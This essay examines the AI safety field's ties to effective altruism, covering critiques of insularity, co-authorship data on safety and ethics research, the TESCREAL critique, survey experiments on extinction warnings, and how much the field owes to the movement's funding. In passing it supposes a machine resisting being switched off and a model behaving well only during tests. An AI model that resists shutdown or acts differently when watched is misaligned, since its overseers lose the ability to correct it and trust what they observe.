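Ahmed and her colleagues describe recruitment and research as reinforcing each other. For example, a prize can both produce new arguments about alignment and persuade an amateur to make a career of it. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they add that members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures the members' continued influence on the debate. They consider understanding this culture crucial to evaluating its claims, because it mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

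That is good advice for anyone who treats agreement within the community as independent confirmation. If 50 researchers learned a forecast from the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. But the study can't show how unusual the community is, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately concentrate on it and don't examine parallel communities in depth. Cancer researchers also have careers advisers, conferences and prizes, and many have strong moral reasons for their work. To find out whether AI safety is more prone to error than cancer research, someone would have to compare how often the two fields correct their mistakes.

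*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is closer to the network, makes a related criticism. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by building their own intellectual community outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased software and unaccountable decisions, and many of them distrust AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety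 terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper in the collection. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within a field. The figure would be about half if authors chose co-authors at random, so the division between the fields is real.

However, the 83.1% figure appears to leave out every link to an author who had worked on both subjects, and those authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them. Counting only those links, 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within a single field.

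Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because a few people hold it together. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered the figure to 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors. A different test gives better evidence of separation. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

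None of this directly measures effective altruism. The safety terms came from surveys of technical problems, including how to make models robust to unfamiliar data. Many engineers study that problem without any interest in extinction. The collection also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the network's work appears. Including them might make the fields look further apart, since forum writers write for the same readers and most ethics researchers don't write for them.

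Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, suggest some less ideological reasons for the division. They surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to find out why so few studies of AI's dangers involve human participants. The 32 respondents who did technical work collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and saw less advantage in studying people. For serious current dangers, researchers who study AI's effects on society rated methods involving human participants 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives, compared with an estimated difference of about 0.42 points for technical researchers.

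On average, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle and lack of money as the second biggest. One interviewee said a typical computational paper cost under $1,000, while another lost a grant and gave up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Others had supervisors who discouraged work with human participants. A young researcher could therefore end up on one side of the divide because of a supervisor or a budget, even with no opinion about longtermism.

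Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so their respondents were probably friendlier to the other side than most. One interviewee still complained that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the two sides mostly shared the same goals and lacked only access to each other's expertise. The researchers did not ask who belonged to effective altruism, so the survey can't show whether members were more insular than non-members.

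### The "TESCREAL" critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres give a more hostile history in a 2024 paper. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share people, money and hopes for a technological utopia, and that the movements descend from early 20th-century eugenics. They think this outlook drives both the companies racing to build AGI and the people who warn that AGI could kill everyone.

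The movements share some members. Bostrom and Sandberg took part in Extropian discussions before they worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, also led the British Eugenics Society. The history fits GiveWell and Giving What We Can less well, because they grew out of Singer's argument about famine relief and attempts to compare charities, not out of transhumanism. The label also covers both transhumanists who want AGI as soon as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

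Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, but their statistical methods work whatever their motives were. Similarly, if a machine is likely to resist being switched off, the history of transhumanism doesn't make it safer. To refute the claim that it is likely to resist, an engineer would have to find a mistake in the reasoning or test the machine.

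A claim's origins can still matter when it has little other support. The claim that a galaxy full of digital minds would be wonderful is a value judgement, which no experiment can check. If most people who share it belong to one small intellectual tradition, others have reason to ask whether those people would have reached it independently. Tracing the movement's ideas to their origins therefore does more damage to its visions of the future than to its warnings about AI.

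Gebru and Torres, who are among the network's harshest critics, also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for, and AGI is supposed to do nearly anything. They therefore recommend building systems with limited, well-defined uses. Some of the people they criticise accept much the same premise. Navaie, who wants stricter standards for alignment research, argues that a general-purpose system's possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can fully establish that it is safe.

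### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Many ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction takes attention, talent and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in three preregistered survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

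Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, because random assignment makes it unlikely that prior differences in opinion explain the result.

The experiments can't rule out other kinds of distraction. Participants read a few headlines, which may affect people differently from several years of news coverage. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction can't also use it to examine biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study donors or researchers, who have to choose how to use limited money and time.

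Other evidence on whether AI safety takes resources from AI ethics is mixed. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, so safety research has not displaced ethics research from the main conferences, although there might have been more ethics papers without it. Moskovitz and Tuna's main alternatives to AI safety were causes such as malaria and factory farming, so most of their AI safety money would probably not have gone to AI ethics otherwise. AI safety more plausibly draws government funding and computer science students away from AI ethics, because the two fields compete for them directly.

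### How much AI safety would exist without the network?

Some concern about AI would have existed without effective altruism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, and I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent their products from failing, leaking secrets or insulting customers. But between Good's article and the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, there was hardly any organised research on the idea. This suggests that an alarming argument is not enough to create a field, but the evidence is imperfect because machines were much less capable then and there was less to study.

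The network's influence is easiest to trace through individuals. Roytburg and Miller credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper, with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. The paper described five problems, including how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully check. Four of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were friends of Karnofsky or advisers to Open Philanthropy. But they were also capable machine-learning researchers, and some of the problems, such as how a system handles unfamiliar data, had already been studied by others. Without effective altruism, they might still have written the paper, but later or with a narrower scope.

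The evidence on funding is less clear. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong writer compares grants with research activity and finds that the two rarely rise together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while in governance the money came before the publications. This suggests that grants did not create interpretability research, but the network may still have supported it through company salaries, which don't count as grants. Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, co-founded Anthropic, which got much of its early money from people in the network.

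The same writer finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada and other countries set up AI safety institutes, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Coefficient Giving's plan to commit over $1 billion in 2026 may have put philanthropy ahead again. Government money is also only partly independent of the network. Britain's institute has employed people the network trained, and its staff have mentored MATS fellows. But ministers had seen ChatGPT for themselves, and would probably have wanted advice about it even without the network.

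Open Philanthropy's survey is direct evidence that the network changed careers, but some respondents might have found the field a few years later anyway. The network's contribution may therefore be mainly a head start. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the field grows by 25% a year and would have begun five years later without effective altruism, it would now be about a third of its present size without it. The gap would be smaller if ChatGPT had drawn thousands of newcomers anyway, and larger if those newcomers had needed existing groups to train them.

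The movement's influence probably also differs by subject. Companies would have paid for research on security and reliability without the movement, because customers demand both. In 2016 they had much less reason to ask whether a future model might behave well only during tests, and the people who did ask were mostly in or near the network.

Researchers could use FTX's collapse to make the estimate less speculative. In late 2022 some groups lost money the Future Fund had promised them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, while similar groups had already been paid or had other funders. Researchers could compare how many people in each set of groups stayed in AI safety and what they published. If most of those who lost their grants continued with other support, the network's money mattered less than its supporters and critics assume. The comparison would still miss people who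 entered the field because of a book or a friend, and it is much harder to estimate what would have happened without those influences.
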